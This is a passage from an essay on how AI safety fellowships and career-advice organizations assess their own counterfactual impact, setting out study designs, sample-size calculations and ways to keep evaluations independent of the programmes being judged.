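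The organizers used the figure in a fundraising appeal before the work was complete. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* gave $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher as a preliminary result and sought at least another $21,000 to keep a minimal version of the camp running.

A critic in the discussion of that appeal objected that the assessment was not independent because the camp had commissioned it. Another participant thought this mattered a great deal. He argued that people very rarely make strongly negative public statements about whoever is paying them, and said he would make an exception only for an evaluator with a long record of neutral reports.

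One organizer replied that the job was a one-off, so the evaluators had no repeat business to protect. The participant answered that paid evaluators still feel indebted, and that in a small field they will meet their client again and will need work from others who are watching. The organizers largely accepted this. One agreed that commissioned evaluators rarely dare to speak up and said that readers should treat the assessment skeptically. The other said that they had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence it, but admitted that outsiders could not know this. They also said that Leech had deliberately stepped back and let Holton lead.

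Those precautions reduce the risk of a biased result but can't rule it out. Readers can learn more by checking the work, because the method is simple enough to repeat. An outsider could look up the same 101 people in a few days and judge how many of the 21 were already heading into AI safety. Any dispute with the evaluators would then probably be about a dozen named careers, which would be far more useful than arguing about motives.

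The critic who had questioned the assessment's independence also thought the evaluators had measured the wrong thing. He said a few researchers do most of the good, so the value of alumni's research matters more than how many alumni do research. He also pointed out that all but two of the papers the camp listed came from 2021 or earlier, and took this as a sign of decline. A defender answered that the list had only eight papers, too few to show a trend. An organizer said the list covered only papers written as camp projects, whereas most of the benefit came from what people did later. One reader who had initially found the criticism persuasive changed their mind after these replies and decided that independence was not crucial in this case.

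A grantmaker who had considered the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund was happy with the fund's grants to the early camps, which agrees with the assessment. But he thought the people leading projects in a later camp were markedly weaker than before, and he recommended against funding it. Arb Research studied camps four to six, so it could not have detected a decline after them. A donor needs to know what the next camp will achieve, and even a careful study of old cohorts is a good guide to that only if the programme has stayed much the same. The grantmaker's opinion was more current, though it rested on his own view of which research directions were promising.

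An alumnus who had given €5,000 to the camp said there was a good chance he would never have become a safety researcher without it. He works at Apollo Research, and said that about four of the six people on his team had attended a camp. This is a participant's view of his own counterfactual, with all the problems that such views have, but he backed it with his own money, which survey respondents don't do.

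### What surveys, short reviews and private studies add

80,000 Hours also has favourable evidence from a source it doesn't control. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it said it had performed well in the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism. Rethink Priorities runs the survey and lets organizations in the movement request questions.

The numbers support the claim. When asked what had been important in getting them involved, 59.2% of respondents chose 80,000 Hours, up from about 20% in 2014 and more than chose any other option. When asked what had most improved their ability to have an impact in the past year, 34.1% chose at least one of its services, second only to the 42.3% who chose personal contact with other people in the movement.

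However, 80,000 Hours helps recruit survey respondents, and 18.5% of them came through it. When the researchers repeated the analysis without those people, the figure fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. That probably corrects too much, since people who followed a link from 80,000 Hours may also have benefited greatly from it, so the fair figure is likely somewhere between the two. 80,000 Hours ranks first even at the lower figure.

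A larger problem is that respondents could choose as many influences as they liked, and picked 3.7 on average. Dividing each person's credit equally among their choices would give 80,000 Hours roughly 16% of the total. Neither 59% nor 16% measures counterfactual impact, because the survey did not ask what would have happened otherwise. It also reached only people who were still involved, so it probably missed those who took bad advice and left the movement.

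The survey is better for comparing influences. Among the most engaged respondents, who probably include many people 80,000 Hours would rate highly, 60.9% said that personal contacts had most improved their ability to have an impact, and 31.9% named an 80,000 Hours service. This fits the organization's conclusion after Cotra's follow-up that people with ties to the movement have many other sources of help. A sceptic in one discussion accepted that 80,000 Hours had enormous influence on effective altruism but objected that this was not the same as impact, because 80,000 Hours steers people towards AI and away from causes that others consider more valuable.

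Sempere's 2021 *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* reviewed a number of groups concerned with the long-term future, including 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities, to find out how useful quantified evaluation would be for this kind of work. He set out the questions that someone would have to answer to estimate each group's impact, but did not produce numbers that could rank them. To do that, he would have had to resolve the remaining uncertainties about each group and convert its results into a common unit. His reviews are therefore a poor test of whether any particular self-assessment was too high, but they are useful evidence that one capable outsider can get as far as listing the right questions without the participants' records.

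The best-informed checks may be ones that outsiders can't read. Ryan Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail, but he heads MATS and is describing documents that belong to its funder. His statement is plausible, because a funder with that much money at stake would be careless not to look. Still, readers don't know what the investigators asked, whether they had a comparison group or how their figures compared with MATS's own.

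Continued funding is only weak evidence that the private findings were good, because a funder may renew a mediocre programme if it is still the best available. If a funder would renew a grant 90% of the time after a good finding and 60% of the time after a mediocre one, someone who thought the two findings equally likely should raise the chance of a good one from 50% to only 60% on hearing that the grant was renewed. Other donors would learn far more from a published summary of a page or two that included the estimated share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway.

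### How large the gap is in other fields

Two or three cases can't establish how much AI safety organizations usually overstate their impact. Fields with hundreds of evaluations give a better idea of the typical gap between insiders' and outsiders' results.

*Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf et al., 2020) compared studies of school programmes from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that reviews education research. Studies that a programme's developers had carried out or paid for found substantially larger benefits than independent studies did. An early version of the paper reported that the benefits were about 70% larger.

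Wolf and colleagues found evidence against the obvious innocent explanation for the gap, that developers evaluate their better products. Developers might also choose tests that suit their programme, run it under unusually good conditions, or leave disappointing studies unpublished, none of which requires falsifying a result. The studies had passed the clearinghouse's standards, so the gap appeared even among evaluations with proper comparison groups. AI safety programmes mostly ask alumni what they would have done otherwise, and those answers are easier to interpret favourably, so their gap could well be larger.

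World Bank staff rate each project when it closes. The Independent Evaluation Group, which is part of the Bank but reports to its board rather than its management, then reviews the staff's report and gives its own rating. It usually rates fewer projects satisfactory than the staff do, by roughly ten percentage points. If staff rate 85 projects in 100 satisfactory and the reviewers agree on about 75, the staff have overstated the number of successes by about 13%.

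That is much less than 70%, but the two figures measure different things and should not be averaged or ranked. One counts projects above a line, so a large disagreement about a very good project doesn't change it, while the other measures the size of an effect. The Bank's staff also know that somebody will review every rating, which may discourage them from being too generous. The reviewers work largely from the staff's own report, so they will miss any problem the report leaves out.

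Errors that don't come from a conflict of interest can be larger than either of these. *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes* describes GiveWell's check of a widely quoted estimate that treating children for intestinal worms bought a year of healthy life for $3.41. GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet, and the corrected figure was $326.43, almost a hundred times higher. The essay also describes GiveWell's own estimate that VillageReach, then its top-rated charity, saved a life for under $1,000. As GiveWell investigated further, it grew less confident until it wasn't sure the charity had made any difference.

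The essay's examples were chosen to show that impressive estimates tend to collapse, so they can't be used to judge how often that happens. But VillageReach got so much scrutiny because it had ranked first, and an error in an organization's favor is most likely at the top of a ranking. Anyone with access to the deworming spreadsheet could have found its mistakes, whether or not they had a stake in the answer. A donor who had to choose between an independent evaluator's verdict and the organization's full calculations might sometimes do better with the calculations.

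## Setting up a check that the organization does not control

An outside evaluator usually depends on the organization for data and a fee, and sometimes for permission to publish. The organization can give up control over all three, which will be easier before anyone knows the result. The steps below are for a fellowship that wants to compare its fellows with applicants it narrowly rejected.

### The procedure, in order

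The fellowship first writes down one main outcome and the date for measuring it. Thomas-Walters proposed full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary outcome. A programme that aims to speed people up, as MATS does, would do better to count the months until each person's first job. The document should also say which cohorts are included, how far below the admission cutoff an applicant can be and still count as a near miss, how to treat people nobody can find, and which calculation gives the main result. The fellowship then posts the document on a public registry that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. Staff have an interest in choosing whichever measure turns out well, but after registration readers would notice if they did.

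Next, the fellowship gives a third party the full list of applicants, with scores and decisions, because staff who control the list can improve the result without falsifying anything. Suppose 56 of 80 fellows (70%) and 48 of 80 near-miss applicants (60%) reach the field. If staff decide that ten of the successful near-miss applicants "weren't really close to the line", the comparison rate falls to 38 of 70 (54%), and the apparent effect rises from 10 points to 16. The third party can check for missing names by comparing the number of applicants on the list with the number the programme announced at the time.

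A programme has to hand over its data before anyone looks up the outcomes. A participant in the 2026 discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit pointed out that MATS could give her design and its own applicant data to an AI model and see the result privately. It could then offer the data to an outsider only if the result was favourable, and nobody could tell from the published study that it had done so. For past cohorts, the best protection is probably for several programmes to hand over all their records at once, so that none can offer only its best years. For a new cohort, a programme can hand over the list on the day it sends out its decisions, when there are no outcomes yet.

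Coders then use public records to judge whether each person reached the outcome, without knowing who got into the programme. A coder who knew and wanted the programme to look good could inflate the effect. If each group of 80 includes ten borderline cases, such as part-time contracts or policy jobs that only touch on AI, counting them for fellows alone adds 12.5 percentage points. Because fellows list the fellowship on their profiles, one person can first copy out everyone's job titles, employers and dates, leaving out every fellowship, and pass these records to two coders who judge separately and report how often they disagreed.

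Fellows may also keep fuller profiles than rejected applicants, which would make the near-miss group look less successful than it is. The report should therefore include the number of people in each group who could not be found. One commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey, which would cost at most $4,000 for a group of 80.

Before the coding starts, the fellowship and the evaluator sign an agreement that sets a publication date. The fellowship may correct factual errors and attach a reply, but it may not delay or withdraw the report. This stops leaders from withholding bad results, a practice that can distort the evidence for a whole field. Suppose many fellowships have no effect, everyone has a 60% chance of entering the field with or without one, and each fellowship compares 80 fellows with 80 other people. By chance, about a quarter of the fellowships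 will find that their fellows entered the field at a rate at least five percentage points higher than the comparison group. If only those fellowships publish, their studies will show an average gain of about ten points.

Finally, the evaluator discloses who paid, how much, who commented on drafts and what changed as a result. Evaluators have an interest in pleasing a client who might recommend them or hire them again. A fixed fee, paid before the results are known, weakens that interest. Publishing the client's comments on the draft lets readers judge how much influence the client had. The organizers of AI Safety Camp could only ask people to take the extent of that influence on trust.

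### Four comparisons

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows against near-miss applicants | Roughly how similar people fared without the programme | Whether a small difference in ability explains the gap |
| Regression discontinuity around the admission score | The effect at the admission line, after allowing for ability | The effect on the strongest applicants |
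| Lottery among near-equal applicants | The effect on people in the draw, whom only chance separates | The effect on anyone outside the draw |
| Asking employers whom they would otherwise have hired | Whether the runner-up would have done the job as well | Whether the fellow would have found another job in the field |

Near-miss applicants are usually a little weaker than fellows, so the simplest comparison tends to favour the programme. Regression discontinuity tries to remove that advantage by using everyone's admission score:

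outcome = a + b × (score − cutoff) + t × admitted + error

Here "admitted" is 1 for fellows and 0 for everyone else, b is how much better people do for each extra point of score, and t, the jump at the cutoff, is the programme's estimated effect. Suppose 80% of fellows and 55% of near-miss applicants reach the field, a gap of 25 percentage points. If fellows scored ten points higher on average and each point raises a person's chances by one percentage point, ability accounts for 10 percentage points of the gap and the programme for 15.

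Researchers have used this design to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator. It needs a score that determines who gets in. If panellists raise favourites' scores past the cutoff, the people just above it are no longer comparable to the people just below it. An unusual number of applicants with scores just above the cutoff is a warning sign. MATS lets mentors choose their own fellows, so it may have no single score. An evaluator could still compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they turned down.

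Admission scores are also noisy. One commenter with experience of technical hiring described a round that failed because panellists had different ideas of a strong candidate, a disagreement that didn't show in the final scores. An evaluator can check for this wherever two panellists scored the same application. A moderate amount of noise helps, because it makes people just above and just below the cutoff more alike. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later reassessed them. The average rating hardly moved, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale, so a half-point difference at the cutoff is weak evidence of who is better.

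She acknowledged that regression discontinuity estimates the effect only for people near the admission cutoff. That estimate helps a funder decide whether a programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but is less helpful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

A lottery gives the most reliable comparison but has drawbacks. People who lose may feel discouraged and stop applying elsewhere, which would harm them and exaggerate the programme's effect. A participant in the discussion suggested telling applicants about the draw from the start and giving those who lose a certificate saying they had qualified for it. This would soften the disappointment, but a certificate that employers value would help the comparison group.

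Of the four answers, only the employer's deals directly with replacement. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, as soon as they make an offer, about the other finalists and what would have happened without the successful applicant. Managers may overrate the person they chose, and are more likely to after working with them for a year.

Each design uses information that people gave for another purpose. Applicants sent in their details to get a place, so Thomas-Walters advised programmes to obtain fresh consent or document a legitimate interest in the research. Programmes were also advised to replace names with codes during the analysis and report nothing about individuals. Asking for fresh consent can leave the list incomplete, which is a problem if the people who refuse differ from those who agree. A consent checkbox on the application form avoids most of this in future rounds.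 A lottery needs consent before anyone applies, and employers should describe the runner-up without naming them.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose 60% of near-miss applicants reach the field and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to 80% among fellows. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning that a programme with no effect would appear to have one only one time in 20, and 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real effect of this size four times in five. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

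n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the near-miss applicants' rate and p₂ the fellows' rate. The first two numbers come from the significance level and the power. With rates of 60% and 80%, this gives 7.84 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 80 people per group. If the rise is only to 70%, the answer is about 355, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample.

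| People in each group | Smallest rise from 60% that the study would reliably detect |
|---|---|
| 12 | None |
| 30 | To about 90% |
| 60 | To about 82% |
| 80 | To about 80% |
| 355 | To about 70% |

With 12 people per group, a standard test would find a significant difference only a little over half the time, even if every fellow reached the field. LASR Labs, with 12 to 16 fellows at a time, would need about 25 cohorts to reach 355 people. ARENA, with about 30 at a time, would need 12 cohorts, and MATS would need three or four at its current size. Several programmes could reach 355 sooner by pooling their applicants, but they would get an average result and learn little about any one programme.

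Regression discontinuity needs still more people, because score and admission are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs about four times as many people as a lottery, or about 1,420 per group to detect a rise from 60% to 70%. Each group alone would be well over half of the 2,000 to 2,500 people Weronika Żurek expects to finish research fellowships in 2026.

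A smaller study can still be useful if the report gives the full range of uncertainty. With 80 people per group and rates of 60% and 70%, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −5 to +25 points. One commenter feared that readers would take such a result as proof that the programme had failed. The result shows only that the effect is unlikely to be 30 points or more, but a donor who had assumed 40 points would learn a lot from it.

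### Two precedents from effective altruism

Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) studied the effect of EAGxAustralia 2023, one of the local effective altruism conferences that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports. They surveyed attendees before the conference and again six months later, and asked the same questions of people who had not gone. They then compared the changes:

effect = (after − before, for attendees) − (after − before, for the others)

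This method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes, so the groups can start from different levels. Attendees started with 12.9 friends in the movement on average, compared with 4.9 for the others, and had donated A$839 in the previous six months, compared with A$2,430 for the others. The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference, which is harder to believe when they differ so much. About 42% of each group dropped out before the second survey, leaving 78 people.

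Of 20 numerical measures, only donations differed significantly. Attendees' donations rose by A$43 and non-attendees' fell by A$1,263, a difference of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh sat on the conference's organizing committee and could have reported that attending kept people generous, but they judged the result probably spurious. Some people donate once a year, and the second survey missed their gifts. Without those people, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer significant. With 20 measures, a single significant result could also easily be due to chance.

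The study's failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that the conference had none. A researcher at Rethink Priorities calculated that the study had only a 22.8% chance of detecting an average change of 0.2 on its answer scales, which is about the size of the change that seemed to occur. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 200 people per group. But Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, so the study is evidence against large changes in the typical attendee.

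A member of the team that runs these conferences welcomed the study but did not expect to change the team's account of how the events do good. He said the events aim mainly to create new jobs and collaborations, and that much of the value often comes from a few cases. He may be right, but his response shows why evaluators should agree on the main outcome with a programme's managers beforehand, so that the managers can't later say the study measured the wrong thing.

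For future conferences, Fodor and Tidmarsh proposed a lottery among about 60 borderline applicants, half of whom would attend. By the calculation above, 30 people per group is enough to detect only a very large effect, so organizers would have to repeat the lottery at several conferences. One of them later suggested a comparison group of people who were accepted but could not attend. This would probably work less well for fellowships, because people who turn one down often have a better offer.

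Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, went further and registered two randomized trials on the Open Science Framework, one of hour-long advising calls and one of a nine-week online course. It turned away about half the applicants at random, then surveyed both groups six months after they applied.

| | Advising calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
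| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course |
| Finished | 62 | 42 |

The analysis included everyone who had been invited and gave valid answers, whether or not they finished. This matters most for the course, because comparing only the 42 finishers with the control group would have credited the course with the effects of their unusual persistence. In the calls trial, the share of people who said they had found a new role that could help them have an impact for animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the invited group than in the control group. People invited to the course were more likely than the control group to report changing their career plans. Neither service noticeably changed attitudes.

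Unequal dropout weakened both trials, because more people in the control groups failed to answer the second survey. Suppose 30 of 100 people in each group found a new role. In the invited group, 24 of those 30 answer the survey, along with 42 of the other 70, so 36% of respondents report a new role. In the control group, only 12 of the 30 answer, along with 35 of the other 70, so 26% of respondents do. The service then appears to have a ten-point effect when it has none.

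Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none were statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers reported this itself in a footnote, without saying there who paid for the reanalysis. The trials were also small for the effects reported. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 people per group, and the calls trial had fewer than 70.

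Checking participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied avoided the dropout problem. Animal Advocacy Careers called the results promising but described the method as subjective. A commenter who had advised on the trials recommended following participants for longer and having an outsider rate their jobs without knowing who had received the service.

When Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) promoted the next cohort, it claimed "an unusually strong body of evidence" that the course helped people change their plans and find relevant jobs. It acknowledged that some participants would have done so anyway, but left out the caveats about the unequal dropout and the reanalysis. For that year, Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) used interviews with participants to count the placements it had caused. Registration and randomization control how an organization produces a result, but not how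 it later describes it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by writing a two-sentence summary, including the main caveat, that the organization agrees to use whenever it cites the study.

### Objections raised in 2026

Many objections to comparison studies concern the strongest participants. The person who said ML4Good runs its cohorts mainly for the best three participants pointed out that a study around the cutoff would compare the 15th candidate with the 16th, but never the top three with anyone similar. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help.

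Her reply works against the claim that these people would never have entered the field without the programme, but it is weaker against the claim that the programme got them started sooner. Suppose one fellow is worth 20 ordinary researchers and starts six months early. That adds the equivalent of ten years of ordinary work, whereas raising a borderline applicant's chance of a five-year career by 20 percentage points adds only one year. Most of a programme's impact could therefore come from people who would have entered the field anyway. An evaluator can examine these people individually, provided the admissions panel names them before the cohort starts, because a panel choosing afterwards would pick the ones who succeeded.

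Some exceptional people may be close to the cutoff, though. The senior researcher whose ratings Thomas-Walters cited had initially rated the two who later did best "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good evaluator, by contrast, couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. Both observations are about small numbers of people, but a programme that keeps its scores can easily check which is true of its own alumni.

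Ryan Kidd objected to a lottery on practical grounds. He said that MATS mentors volunteer their time and that the best of them want to work only with the strongest applicants. He called mentors MATS's main client and said it couldn't make them accept someone they hadn't chosen. This is a good reason for MATS not to randomize its whole intake. But a lottery could still decide between two applicants when a mentor names both and would be equally happy to take either, and the objection doesn't apply to studies of past applicants.

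Kidd also argued that time is too short. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so a cohort with slightly weaker fellows could do lasting harm, and MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters answered that urgency is a reason for a retrospective study, which would not delay any cohort or change which fellows mentors get. The oldest cohorts could be studied now, because applicants to MATS's fourth programme, which ran in summer 2023, already have about three years of career history. One commenter with a background in global health thought that was the minimum needed to measure a speed-up.

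Kidd defended private evaluations by expert funders partly on the grounds that people in the field still disagree about whether RLHF, a way of training AI models on human ratings, has been good or bad for safety. An outsider can check whether a person works at an AI safety organization 18 months after applying without settling that disagreement. The outsider can then estimate how many people a programme added to the field and leave the funder to judge the value of their research. One participant asked Coefficient Giving to publish its own analyses of grants above $10 million, since it has presumably done most of the work already.

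Kidd also asked what anyone would do differently after seeing the results. He suggested that the results might help people compare fellowships with other ways of improving AI safety, or help MATS staff choose more valuable work. The commenter who had proposed a randomized trial thought the details would be more useful than the overall result, for example a finding that fellows found more jobs than rejected applicants but not better ones. A study is of little use to a funder who would renew a grant whatever the result, but it could still be useful to a donor choosing between programmes or an applicant deciding whether to give up a job to attend one.

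### Who could pay for the work and hold the data

Looking people up costs little compared with running programmes. If finding and assessing each person takes two hours at $50 an hour, a study of 160 people costs $16,000 and one of 710 costs $71,000. Design, legal advice and writing could double or triple these figures, but even $200,000 would be 0.4% of the $50 million that Coefficient Giving committed to Kairos. Fodor and Tidmarsh put the full cost of their study at roughly A$10,000 and cited a common guideline of spending about 10% of a programme's costs on evaluation.

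Coefficient Giving is the most obvious funder for such a check. Its *Going Bigger* (2026) lists research on how to evaluate impact in giving and careers as one of the four main areas of one of its funds. In August 2026, that fund announced $13.1 million in grants to 28 organizations that help people into high-impact careers. One grant supports an effort by the ODI Fellowship, which places economists in the governments of low- and middle-income countries, to measure its own long-term impact.

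Coefficient Giving has been less decisive about common standards. Its *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reported "a wide range of how applicants monitor their outcomes" and said the organization was considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. After an earlier open call, when it was still named Open Philanthropy, it had similarly found wide variation in how groups estimated their counterfactual impact. A shared definition of a placement, with a fixed date for counting it, would make results comparable even before anyone ran a study.

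Coefficient Giving's grants give it a stake in the results, so it should not choose the evaluator or approve the report. It could make participation a condition of funding, which would stop successful programmes from opting out. Alternatively, programmes could pay into a common pool in proportion to their budgets and let someone else choose the evaluator. Kidd could then help pay for an independent evaluator without choosing who checks MATS. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, speaking personally, suggested applying to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which is part of the Centre.

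An organization that runs no fellowship should host the applicant data. Kairos's planned database, Talent Commons, could supply much of the infrastructure, but Kairos would then hold its competitors' records as well as its own. A university would be a safer choice, because it has no programme to defend and its ethics board could review the consent arrangements. Christopher Clay's collection of 647 fellows' profiles, which he shares on request, could provide initial data on outcomes, but the study would still need data on rejected applicants.

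### What to disclose when there is no study

An organization that can't afford a comparison group can still publish a page like the one below. The answers describe an invented fellowship. "Not estimated" is an acceptable answer in any row.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| People at each stage | 500 applied, 40 got in, 38 finished, 30 answered the survey |
| Outcome and date | Paid, full-time AI safety work 18 months after the admission decision; we chose this before the cohort started |
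| Result for everyone admitted | 18 in the field, 9 not, 13 unknown |
| Already in the field at the start | 4 of the 40 |
| Survey question and separate answers | "Would you be in your current role without us?" 6 probably not, 11 possibly not, 13 yes |
| Baseline | Speed-up of six months, from alumni's own estimates; no comparison group |
| Replacement | Not estimated |
| Other programmes | 12 of the 40 attended another fellowship; we count them in full |
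| Full cost | $900,000 including salaries, plus about 2,000 unpaid hours from mentors |
| Who did the work | Our programme manager collected the data and wrote the report; our director and largest funder commented on a draft |
| What we left out | We also tracked publications, which did not increase; we never followed up our first cohort |
| What changed since the last report | We used to count internships; by that definition, the result would be 23 in the field |
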